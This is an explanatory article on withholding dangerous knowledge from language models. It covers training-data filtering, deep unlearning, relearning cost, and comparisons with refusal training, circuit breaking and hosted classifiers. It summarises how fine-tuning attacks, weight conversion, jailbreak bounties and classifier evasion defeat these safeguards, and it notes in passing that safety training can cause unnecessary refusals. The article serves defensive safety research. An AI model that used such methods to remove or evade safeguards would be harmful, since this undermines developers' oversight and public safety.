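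Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. When they had to pick a typical food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. They had none of the distances in their prompts and did not write out their reasoning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably made the connection during training, where nobody could see it.

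The experiment is weaker evidence about withheld knowledge than it may seem, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including its location and food, and training had to connect a new name to that knowledge. A model that has never learned a dangerous fact has no existing knowledge of it to connect the clues to.

Another of their experiments comes closer. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions could often state the rule, even an unusual one such as x + 883, but they struggled with more complicated formulas. All these experiments also used thousands of similar training examples about the same few things, whereas clues on the web are scattered among unrelated text.

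Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this where it would matter for safety. But GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. On the city task, for example, GPT-4's average error in predicting distances was about 180 km, versus about 280 km for GPT-3.5. They caution that the two models may differ in more than size.

Related experiments have found that models can also act on facts that appeared only in their training data. In one experiment, described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When a prompt later told the model that it was Pangolin, it replied in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies inference in the other direction, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain later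 examples of behaviour.

### Removing the supporting facts

Researchers have also studied which other facts a developer must remove from a model to make one unlearned fact unrecoverable. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between superficial unlearning, which removes a fact but leaves others from which someone could deduce it, and deep unlearning, which also prevents that deduction.

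Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, applied this idea to models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, using family ties and other relationships in the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the facts that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The sibling relationship can then be deduced through either parent. Each path depends on two facts, so removing either fact blocks it. Among the sets of facts whose removal would block every path, Wang and colleagues' method looks for the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

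Suppose the model has these confidences, chosen here only for illustration:

- Arthur is Ron's father: 0.9
- Arthur is Ginny's father: 0.6
- Molly is Ron's mother: 0.8
- Molly is Ginny's mother: 0.7

The solution with the lowest total penalty is to remove the two facts about Ginny (0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3). The model then can't deduce that Ron is her brother, but it also no longer knows who her parents are, which is the same problem as in the zebra example.

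Wang and colleagues found that removing only the target fact usually achieved little, because the model could still deduce it from other facts. Removing every supporting fact they found seriously damaged the model's other abilities, while removing only a minimal set did less damage. Questioning the model also missed some of the connections that allow such deductions, and the researchers found more of them when they also decoded names from its internal activations.

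The standard for deep unlearning is cautious because it requires the model to lose at least one fact on every path to the answer, whether or not the model would ever have combined those facts. This is sensible for safety, but a model that fails the standard won't necessarily deduce the answer.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to science. Two people with the same parents are siblings by definition, but laboratories have to measure how a mutation changes the way a virus spreads, and a model that reasons from general biology may produce only a plausible guess. Withheld knowledge of computer security seems easier to infer, since many attacks follow from how software works, and a model that programs well already knows much of that. A model can probably infer principles and likely approaches more easily than experimental results or practical skill.

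No one seems to have directly tested whether a large model, or one trained to reason at length, can reconstruct a withheld scientific domain from neighbouring fields. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) offers a benchmark for recovering knowledge through several steps of reasoning, but it covers basic forms of logic with everyday examples, such as who can swim. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) comes closer. It proposes removing a scientific result and everything that directly supports it, then asking the model to derive the result again. The experiment is meant to test whether AI can make discoveries, but it would also show how well a restriction holds.

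Unlearned models would be poor subjects for testing whether a model can rediscover withheld knowledge, because they often keep traces of what they have supposedly lost, and a success could be recall instead of discovery. A model that never saw the knowledge would be better. Levine and colleagues suggest asking models like talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but they haven't reported any results.

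The model talkie also shows how easily leaked knowledge could be mistaken for a discovery. Its developers filtered out documents that seemed to come from after 1930, yet it still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. It can't have deduced these facts from earlier text, so the filter must have missed some later documents. With a scientific result, it would be much harder to tell whether the model had deduced it or learned it from a mislabelled document.

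Filtering more broadly could reduce the risk by leaving fewer supporting facts, but it makes the model worse at neighbouring subjects. Monitoring the model's written reasoning, as Rathi and Radford suggest, has a smaller downside. But it works only if the provider can see the model's output, and it catches only reasoning that happens when the model answers, so it could miss cases like GPT-3.5 identifying Paris without writing out any steps.

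### Learning from text that other models wrote

Models that know a withheld domain can also pass facts or procedures from it to new models through the text they write. An unfiltered chatbot might explain a virology paper to someone who posts the explanation online, where it could end up in a later model's training data. Developers also use existing models to write training examples for new ones, and some of those examples could touch on the domain.

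Filters can catch this text too, but they may miss more of it. For example, a summary for general readers might contain none of the technical terms on a filter's keyword list.

The evidence for this route is mostly anecdotal, and no controlled experiment seems to have measured how much of a withheld domain can return this way. When Levine and colleagues turned scanned pages into text for talkie, modern transcription systems, which use AI models that read images, were more accurate than older software but tended to insert modern facts into the old documents.

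Avoiding these systems can make the trained model worse. In tests with equal computing power, a model trained on the older software's transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues are now developing their own transcription system for historical text.

Talkie's developers had similar trouble teaching it to hold a conversation. They began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks from the period, but then used one Claude model to rate talkie's answers and another to converse with it for further training examples. After the rating stage, an earlier seven-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of online lists. Ratings mainly affect a model's manner because they contain no facts, but conversations written by another model can also contain facts.

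The closest evidence from a hazardous domain comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who had Claude write false biology papers. Training on these papers often raised filtered models' scores. This is weak evidence that the models gained real knowledge, since they may only have become better at guessing.

A developer can limit this route by running the same filter on model-written text as on all other training data, and by adding chatbot-style explanations to the examples that train the filter. The developer can also have a filtered model write the training examples. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments support this, since students trained on an unlearned model's outputs picked up little of the knowledge that model still had. Levine and colleagues plan something similar, and hope to use their own historical models to rate talkie's answers. A filtered model may write worse examples near the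 edge of the withheld domain, where it knows less. A developer might therefore use it only for subjects close to that edge and have a stronger model write the rest.

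## Testing how well the restriction holds

Withheld knowledge can return in several ways, so showing that a model lacks it requires testing the model both at release and after someone has tried to restore the knowledge. Much of the evidence so far comes from multiple-choice exams, and the usual one for hazardous biology, WMDP-Bio, is easy to game.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, with no knowledge of biology. This is probably because question writers add detail to the correct option to make sure it is strictly true.

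To find the questions with this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models only the answer options. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. At least one of them, Llama 3.3, probably hadn't memorized the published test, since its training data reportedly ended before the benchmark came out. All three models got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the test. The researchers removed these and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

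The correction makes a large difference for filtered models. The model with the weak filter scored 41% on the full test, with 57% on the shortcut questions and only 34% on the rest. Removing the shortcut questions cuts its lead over guessing from 16 points to 9, which suggests that it retained less knowledge than its full score indicates.

The robust subset still lets a model compare the options. The fill-in-the-answer, or cloze, format prevents this by scoring each option separately, with a correction for length. It doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

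Neither correction is perfect. A well-informed model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question because only one of the four statements is true, so the robust subset probably leaves out some questions that do test knowledge. The fill-in format is hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full test but 46% in the fill-in format, so a low score in this format is weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than it seems.

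The two formats can also give conflicting results about whether an attack worked. When O'Brien and colleagues interfered directly with the filtered models' activations, the attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed in the fill-in format. They suspect that the attack had taught the models to exploit the multiple-choice test. A developer who reports only one format could therefore make the same model look either vulnerable or safe.

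### Relearning cost as a hitting time

An exam at release doesn't measure how quickly someone could teach the model what it lacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this relearning cost as a hitting time, a term from probability theory for the first moment at which a process reaches a given level:

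τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

Here θ_t is the model's weights after t steps of the attack, and L is the average loss on the attacker's dataset. E averages over the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and ε is the loss at which the attack counts as a success. If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite.

As an illustration, suppose the loss starts at 3, the attacker needs to lower it to 2, and each training step reduces it by 1%. The attack takes 41 steps. A defence that raises the starting loss to 4 increases this to 69 steps, and one that instead halves the speed of learning increases it to 81. The exam score at release can reflect the first kind of defence but not the second.

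A hitting time describes an attack as much as a model, and it can change a great deal with the details:

- **Data.** The formula uses the loss on the attacker's own training data, which can fall because the model has memorised the examples. A tester should also use questions that the attack didn't include.
- **Optimiser and settings.** The result depends on the training algorithm, the size of each step and which weights the attacker changes. A poor choice makes a defence look strong, so a guarantee has to hold for the fastest attack in the range the defender wants to resist.
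- **Required utility.** An attack can remove a model's safeguards and ruin its abilities at the same time. In one case that Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, describe, a search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B reduced its score on a general exam from 59% to 18%. A model like that may agree to help with anything but be of little use, so they count only attacks that cost the model at most a tenth of its score.

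Steps are also a poor unit for comparing studies, because each step can process one example or hundreds. According to O'Brien and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks, Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example in each, while Tamirisa and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps with as many as 128. The second attack used a sixth as many steps but could have processed more than 20 times as many examples. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack ran for 10,000 steps with 16 examples in each, which is 20 times Tamirisa and colleagues' maximum number of steps but only 2.5 times their maximum number of examples.

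### Why removing information doesn't guarantee resistance

It would be convenient to skip these attacks and show that a model contains no information about the withheld domain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ask whether such a measurement could certify a minimum relearning cost. They measure information as mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their argument goes as follows:

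1. Suppose a filter removes every harmful document, and nothing else in training depended on those documents. The weights then carry exactly zero information about them. But this covers only that set of documents, and the model may have learned related skills from harmless text.
2. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers and still respond differently to further training. Converting one set into another leaves the information unchanged but can change the relearning cost.
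3. A guarantee based only on information would have to give all these versions the same minimum number of steps. It can therefore promise no more than the fastest-learning version takes.
4. At least one model with zero information relearns in a single step, so a universal guarantee for zero information can't promise more than one step.

The model in the last step of the argument is tiny. Its input X is either +1 or −1, and the task it should not be able to do is to repeat X. It outputs a × X, where a is its only weight, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is

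L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, where the model is perfect.

Adding a second weight shows why the form of the weights matters. Suppose the model outputs a × b × X. With a = 0 and b = 1, it always outputs 0, and one step of training again makes it perfect. With both weights at 0, it also always outputs 0, but the slope is zero in every direction, so ordinary training never changes the weights. Someone who could see only the models' answers could not tell the two apart.

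The order of training can also affect how long relearning takes. In another small construction, a single harmful example appears either early or late among harmless ones. In both cases, one can recover the example's label exactly from the final weight, but relearning takes longer if the example came early, because later training has shrunk its effect. Experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, showed a similar trend.

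The proof is sound, but it shows only that information alone can't guarantee slow relearning for every possible model. It leaves open how quickly a typical filtered model relearns. The toy model needs only one number to learn its whole domain, while a language model that was never trained on virology lacks thousands of separate facts, which the attacker has to supply. The general result about how equivalent weights change learning assumes plain gradient descent, so other training algorithms need their own analysis. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, but they argue that a developer can't cite a filter's thoroughness as proof that it will.

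### A second look at the filtered biology models

They then tested the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, using WMDP-Bio and an attack of 293 steps. They attacked the models as released and also after converting their weights to equivalent ones, which takes very little computing and in principle doesn't change any of the models' answers. The table gives the average final accuracy over three runs and the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

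| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, converted to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, converted to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the converted filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the hazardous text, took longer to reach 60% than the released filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written, and that filtering may have little or no effect once this is taken into account.

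That is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, and elsewhere in the paper they limit it to these runs and this budget. The attack had about 3% as many steps as the original one. On held-out questions, which test knowledge better, the converted filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, although three runs are too few to be sure of a gap that size. The headline comparison also uses a sped-up filtered model but an unfiltered model as released. An attacker who can speed up one can presumably speed up the other, so comparing both at their fastest would be more informative.

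The shortcut problem may also affect this test. If the held-out questions came from the full benchmark, the filtered model's 45% score is about what it would get by choosing the longest answer.

Even so, the experiment is a problem for anyone who relies on step counts. Converting the unfiltered model's weights, which doesn't change its answers, raised its step count from 125 to 225, a bigger change than filtering made. In a single run on a very small BERT model that had gone through unlearning, the effect was larger, with conversion cutting relearning from 280 steps to 25. Testers should therefore treat this kind of conversion as part of the attack. A training method whose speed doesn't depend on how the weights are written might avoid the problem, but Rosati and colleagues leave this for later work.

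### Whether data or computing is the real barrier

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, whereas pretraining one of their models took about 15,632 processor-hours on the slightly older H100:

- Attack: 2 × 17 = 34 processor-hours
- Share of pretraining: 34 ÷ 15,632 ≈ 0.2%

At $4 an hour, the H100 price Wei and colleagues assumed in their tests of Evo 2, this comes to about $136. Forty attempts with different settings would cost about $5,400. By contrast, Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP data and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good data may be the main bottleneck, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

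Copying their attack would cost less than the $200,000. That figure covers computer security and chemistry as well as biology, and it includes the benchmark questions, which experts had to write. The training text consists of published papers, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good fine-tuning set would likely cost tens of thousands of dollars. A language model could probably do much of the sorting today. An attacker would still need some way to check whether the training had worked, which also takes expertise.

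Getting the data seems to be a serious barrier mainly where the important material is unpublished or hard to recognise. For knowledge already in the open literature, neither the data nor the computing required would stop a determined group.

Computing becomes a bigger obstacle for attackers as models grow. If cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a 500-billion-parameter model would take about 2,500 processor-hours, or $10,000, and need many processors working together. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect this to concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

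They sort attackers into ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They warn that these groups can't be considered separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable group willing to share its work.

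### Attackers who could train their own model

A reader of the 2024 proposal for training-time domain authorization objected that the group behind it had tested representation noising with only 10,000 examples, a tiny attack. The reader argued that people who want to unlock open models might together spend $1 million or more, and that a state or a large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The reader saw no promising way to stop attackers that well funded.

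Rosati agreed that the point was critical and that his group's attacks had been very small. He conceded that these defences would do nothing against a group able to train its own model, but thought they were still worth having against everyone with less money. He suggested that future models might cost billions or trillions of dollars to train, and that governments might be able to detect anyone training one from scratch. A defence that made fine-tuning cost almost as much as pretraining would then be very valuable.

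This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the model being expensive to train. Ten percent of the pretraining of a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about 1,560 processor-hours, or 46 times as many as the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. The whole pretraining run would cost about $63,000 at $4 per processor-hour, so an attacker with $1 million could train the model from scratch many times if they had the data and the skill.

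No published test has shown resistance close to the level Rosati hopes for. All comparable open models would also need that resistance, because an attacker who finds one model hard to retrain can start from another.

### Attacks on refusal training

*TamperBench* is the broadest comparison of tampering attacks so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of attack, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing it was. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while keeping most of the model's general ability. Preliminary attacks on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, using only 64 training examples, reached 0.86 and 0.93.

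Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with extra protection against tampering. The best of these, made with Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR method, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on a general exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected model.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defence.

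These results are about refusal, and the benchmark didn't include models with filtered training data. A high score means a model's answers are detailed and convincing, but not necessarily correct. The results are strong evidence against relying on refusal training in an open-weight model, but they don't show how well a restriction holds up when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

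OpenAI tried to find out how much a skilled attacker could add to existing dangers by using its open-weight gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse in biology and computer security, then compared the result with other open and closed models. This test is more demanding than most because OpenAI has staff and data that few attackers could match.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the study found the pretraining data filtering applied to gpt-oss ineffective. OpenAI had only halved several biology datasets, so the result may apply only to this filter and not to filtering in general.

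O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI describes its fine-tuning as extensive but doesn't report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Without these figures, outsiders can't compare the size of this fine-tuning attack with that of others.

Comparing a release with existing models measures how much risk the release adds, but the result depends on which models are already available. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add only a little risk but together add a lot, so a developer also needs a risk limit that stays fixed as other models are released.

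### Why studies disagree about filtering and unlearning

Filtering lasted 1.5 times as long as unlearning in Rathi and Radford's test of document filtering, six or seven times as long in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models, and more than ten times as long in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference comes from the studies measuring different things.

Rathi and Radford, like Shilov and colleagues, trained each model until it predicted text from the withheld domain as well as an unfiltered model did. Some of that improvement comes from learning how the texts are written, which is quick. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested their models with exams during an attack of fixed length. Their filtered models hadn't caught up when the attack ended, so the comparison gives only a minimum for how much training catching up takes. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, while the other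 two groups compared it with RMU.

The filters also differ. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic, and that the details of the filter matter.

Results can also depend on who runs the attack. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, note that papers proposing a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred. Researchers who have built a defence have less reason than outside testers to keep looking for settings that break it.

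Filtering outperformed unlearning in all three direct comparisons, but how much better it works is less well established. Measuring the difference reliably would require attacking filtered and unlearned versions of the same model with the same data and the same search over settings, and converting the weights of both to their fastest-learning form.

### What to report before release

Model cards for open-weight models rarely contain enough to judge a claim of ignorance. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate tampering before release, give auditors full access to the weights, and publish detailed evaluation data. Rosati and colleagues want reports to state the form of the weights, which of them the attacker trained, the optimiser and the effort spent on tuning. Together with the measurement problems above, this suggests that a developer who claims to have withheld a domain should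 publish at least:

- the written definition of the domain, how much data the filter removed, and its error rates on a sample of the real corpus
- scores on the withheld domain with shortcut questions removed and in the fill-in format, next to those of an unfiltered model or the closest available substitute
- the strongest attack tried, with its data, total tokens, processor-hours and number of settings searched, and whether the testers converted the weights
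- performance on held-out questions throughout the attack, along with general ability, so that readers can apply their own threshold
- results for the model with a search tool, since filtering doesn't stop it from using what it reads
- the same tests on comparable models that are already public
- who ran the attacks, and whether they had any part in building the defence

If the attack never succeeded, the developer should report the budget at which it stopped, and not call the model resistant without qualification. The developer could share the exact recipe for a successful attack only with auditors, since the public needs to know the attack's budget and outcome more than its method.

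The report also needs updating. Tse and colleagues say that developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools the model can use or form of release. For an open-weight model, all of this has to happen before the developer releases the weights. Z.AI staged its 2026 release of GLM-5.3 this way. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

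## Withholding knowledge compared with training a model to refuse

A developer can avoid the difficulties of filtering by letting the model learn everything and then training it to refuse certain requests. This is cheaper, and it keeps the knowledge available to people with good reasons to use it. But the knowledge stays in the model, where someone else may be able to get at it.

### What refusal training changes

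Refusal training comes after pretraining, when a model will answer a dangerous question as readily as any other. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests along with the answers it wants, including refusals, and trains the model to imitate those answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, and some replace the human judges with another AI system that judges answers against written principles.

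For a single example in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

L = −log p(refusal | request)

where p is the probability that the model gives the refusal when it receives the request. If p is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. If training raises p to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1. The formula scores only the answer, so training can lower the loss without changing the parameters that store the facts. It only has to change which answer the model produces.

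In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in models small enough to inspect. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned to count the letter "a" in a string and fine-tuned it to count the letter "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made it good at counting "a" again and worse at the new task. They call the small added part a wrapper. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes changed the model more deeply.

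A second experiment was closer to refusal training. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they fine-tuned these models, and a control model that had never seen a story with a twist, to write twists. The table gives the percentage of stories with twists for the control and for one of the two versions that wrote twists as often as the control before this final fine-tuning.

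| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The two models behaved alike at first, but the one that had previously learned to write twists recovered faster. The individual percentages are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth and so each probably comes from about 16 stories. But all six versions that had learned twists scored higher than the control after 30 steps and after 300, although some of them also started higher.

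Large chatbots behave as this account predicts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo their safety training, and that a cleverly worded prompt can bypass it without further training. This evidence is indirect because it shows that the knowledge returns quickly, but not where the model kept it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that little research has looked at how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a model.

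### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking is a stronger method for a finished model because it changes how the model processes a subject, not just how it answers. The developer attaches small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to several layers. The developer then trains them to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and, on text from the withheld domain, to make the activations orthogonal (at right angles) to what they were.

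Suppose a layer's activations on a harmful passage were just two numbers, (3, 4). Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying them term by term and adding the results gives zero. The adapters could make the new activations orthogonal to the original ones by changing them to (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The later layers were trained to process (3, 4), so they should no longer be able to extract much meaning from the passage.

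O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version that adds latent adversarial training. This method disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and teaches the model to resist it. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

### Classifiers on hosted models

A company that hosts a model can also use a separate system to check the model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. The developer generates training examples for the classifiers from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content. To cover a new threat, the developer can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

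Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper version that they built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works from the activations the main model has already computed:

p(harmful) = σ(W · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached the larger classifier.

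In a month of background testing on real traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers also made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it over an estimated 1,736 hours. Each tester looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No method worked on all eight, but one got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

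These are Anthropic's own figures, and one success is too few to measure a rate precisely. Testers of the older system found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but some of the apparent improvement could be luck.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found methods that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate version of the system. If paid testers find no such method, that therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

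Evading a classifier can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of evading the older classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

### Filtering and circuit breaking side by side

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with an unfiltered model that had gone through circuit breaking. The two approaches performed similarly under ordinary questioning. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the models saw all the answer options together, and filtering when they scored each option separately. Both had little effect on general ability.

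Results were also mixed for attacks made through the prompt. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, while filtering did better, on average, against prompts that a computer search had optimised to bring out correct answers.

Filtering lasted much longer than circuit breaking when the attacker fine-tuned the model on biology papers. The difference was just as clear with harmless data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not help the filtered models relearn the subject.

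A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records could remove the safeguard without knowing it. Jain and colleagues warned of such accidents in 2023. The likely reason is that training on ordinary text does nothing to preserve the wrapper, so small changes made for other purposes can disable it. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge for those changes to uncover.

Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the best overall results. The combination resisted worked examples and direct interference with the model's activations better than filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests.

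These experiments didn't include ordinary refusal training, since none of the models was a chatbot. They show that filtering outlasts one of the stronger treatments for a finished model, so it would probably also outlast refusal training. A direct test on the same hazardous subject would settle whether it does.

### The case for teaching first

Developers should weigh durability against the loss of useful knowledge. A model that knows virology can help far more people design vaccines than build weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use material would severely degrade models for science, medicine and security. A narrower filter does less damage but leaves in more material that an attacker could use.

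Teaching first also lets a company correct an overcautious rule, or relax it for vetted users, without retraining the main model.

A safeguard on a model's answers can also cover dangers that nobody anticipated when choosing the training data. The Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis. A filter on training documents would probably keep both subjects, but a classifier checking the answers could still recognise the harmful one. Siddiqui and colleagues agree that checks on a running system are the best defence against knowledge that a model pieces together itself.

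Finally, a model may need to understand a danger to recognise it. The experiments on toxic text partly support this, since models trained on more of it were sometimes easier to correct. If the same were true of dangerous science, filtering could leave a model unable to tell which questions to refuse.

### Whether an ignorant model can learn to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested this with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, using medicine as the withheld domain. They took models already trained to chat and fine-tuned them on common health questions paired with one-sentence refusals, and on general requests paired with normal answers. If the training worked, a model would refuse new health questions and still answer other new requests.

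The method of filtering made a large difference:

- The model trained with token removal, in which a placeholder replaces each medical token, refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model. It showed no notable increase in refusals of other requests.
- The model trained with loss masking, which sees medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. It also left other requests alone.
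- The model trained on filtered documents learned the wrong lesson. It refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn after token removal because the model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This distinction doesn't help with toxic text, since an insult can consist entirely of familiar words. Their explanation may also account for the failure of document filtering. Many medical words remain in documents that are mostly about other subjects, so a document-filtered model was still trained on enough medical text that medicine doesn't stand out as new.

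The result is good evidence that a model can refuse questions about a subject it hasn't learned. But the task was to refuse an entire subject, and real safeguards usually need finer distinctions. When Rathi and Radford tested whether the models' activations could separate neurology from infectious disease, the filtered models did poorly. A model that had learned no virology might refuse questions about vaccines as well as weapons, or fail to refuse a dangerous request phrased in everyday words.

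A separate classifier can make the finer distinction, because it can contain knowledge of the subject that the main model lacks. A probe is less certain to work, since it relies on the main model's activations. Probes on Rathi and Radford's filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, so a probe could probably still detect the general subject. The separate, larger classifier would then have to determine whether a particular question was harmful.

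### Two different goals

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model can do, as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment aims to make a model follow people's intentions and values, so the right answer depends on context. A question about a poison may be reasonable from a toxicology student and alarming from someone else. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. A hard limit would rule out some help, such as detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user gave.

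They answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no other control, because it would already refuse when it should. They reply that a judgement that depends on context can always be manipulated through that context, so the model needs another safeguard. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but think it worthwhile to make misuse harder for attackers with limited resources, who are the great majority.

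Their first reply is convincing for current models, which people can deceive, but weaker for the hypothetical model in the objection, which might see through the deception. In practice, separating the goals helps developers decide what to test. They can check alignment by looking at how a model responds to realistic requests, but to check a hard limit they have to try to bring out the capability by every means an attacker might use, including fine-tuning. A model trained to refuse can do well on the first test and still fail the second.

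Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the performance loss developers see after safety training. Unnecessary refusals are consistent with this idea. If they are right, moving some of the control into the training data or classifiers could leave the main model more helpful.

### How the approaches compare

| | Filtering | Refusal training | Circuit breaking | Classifiers on a hosted model |
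|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Most of the knowledge | Willingness to answer | Normal processing of the subject | Nothing from the model; it blocks exchanges |
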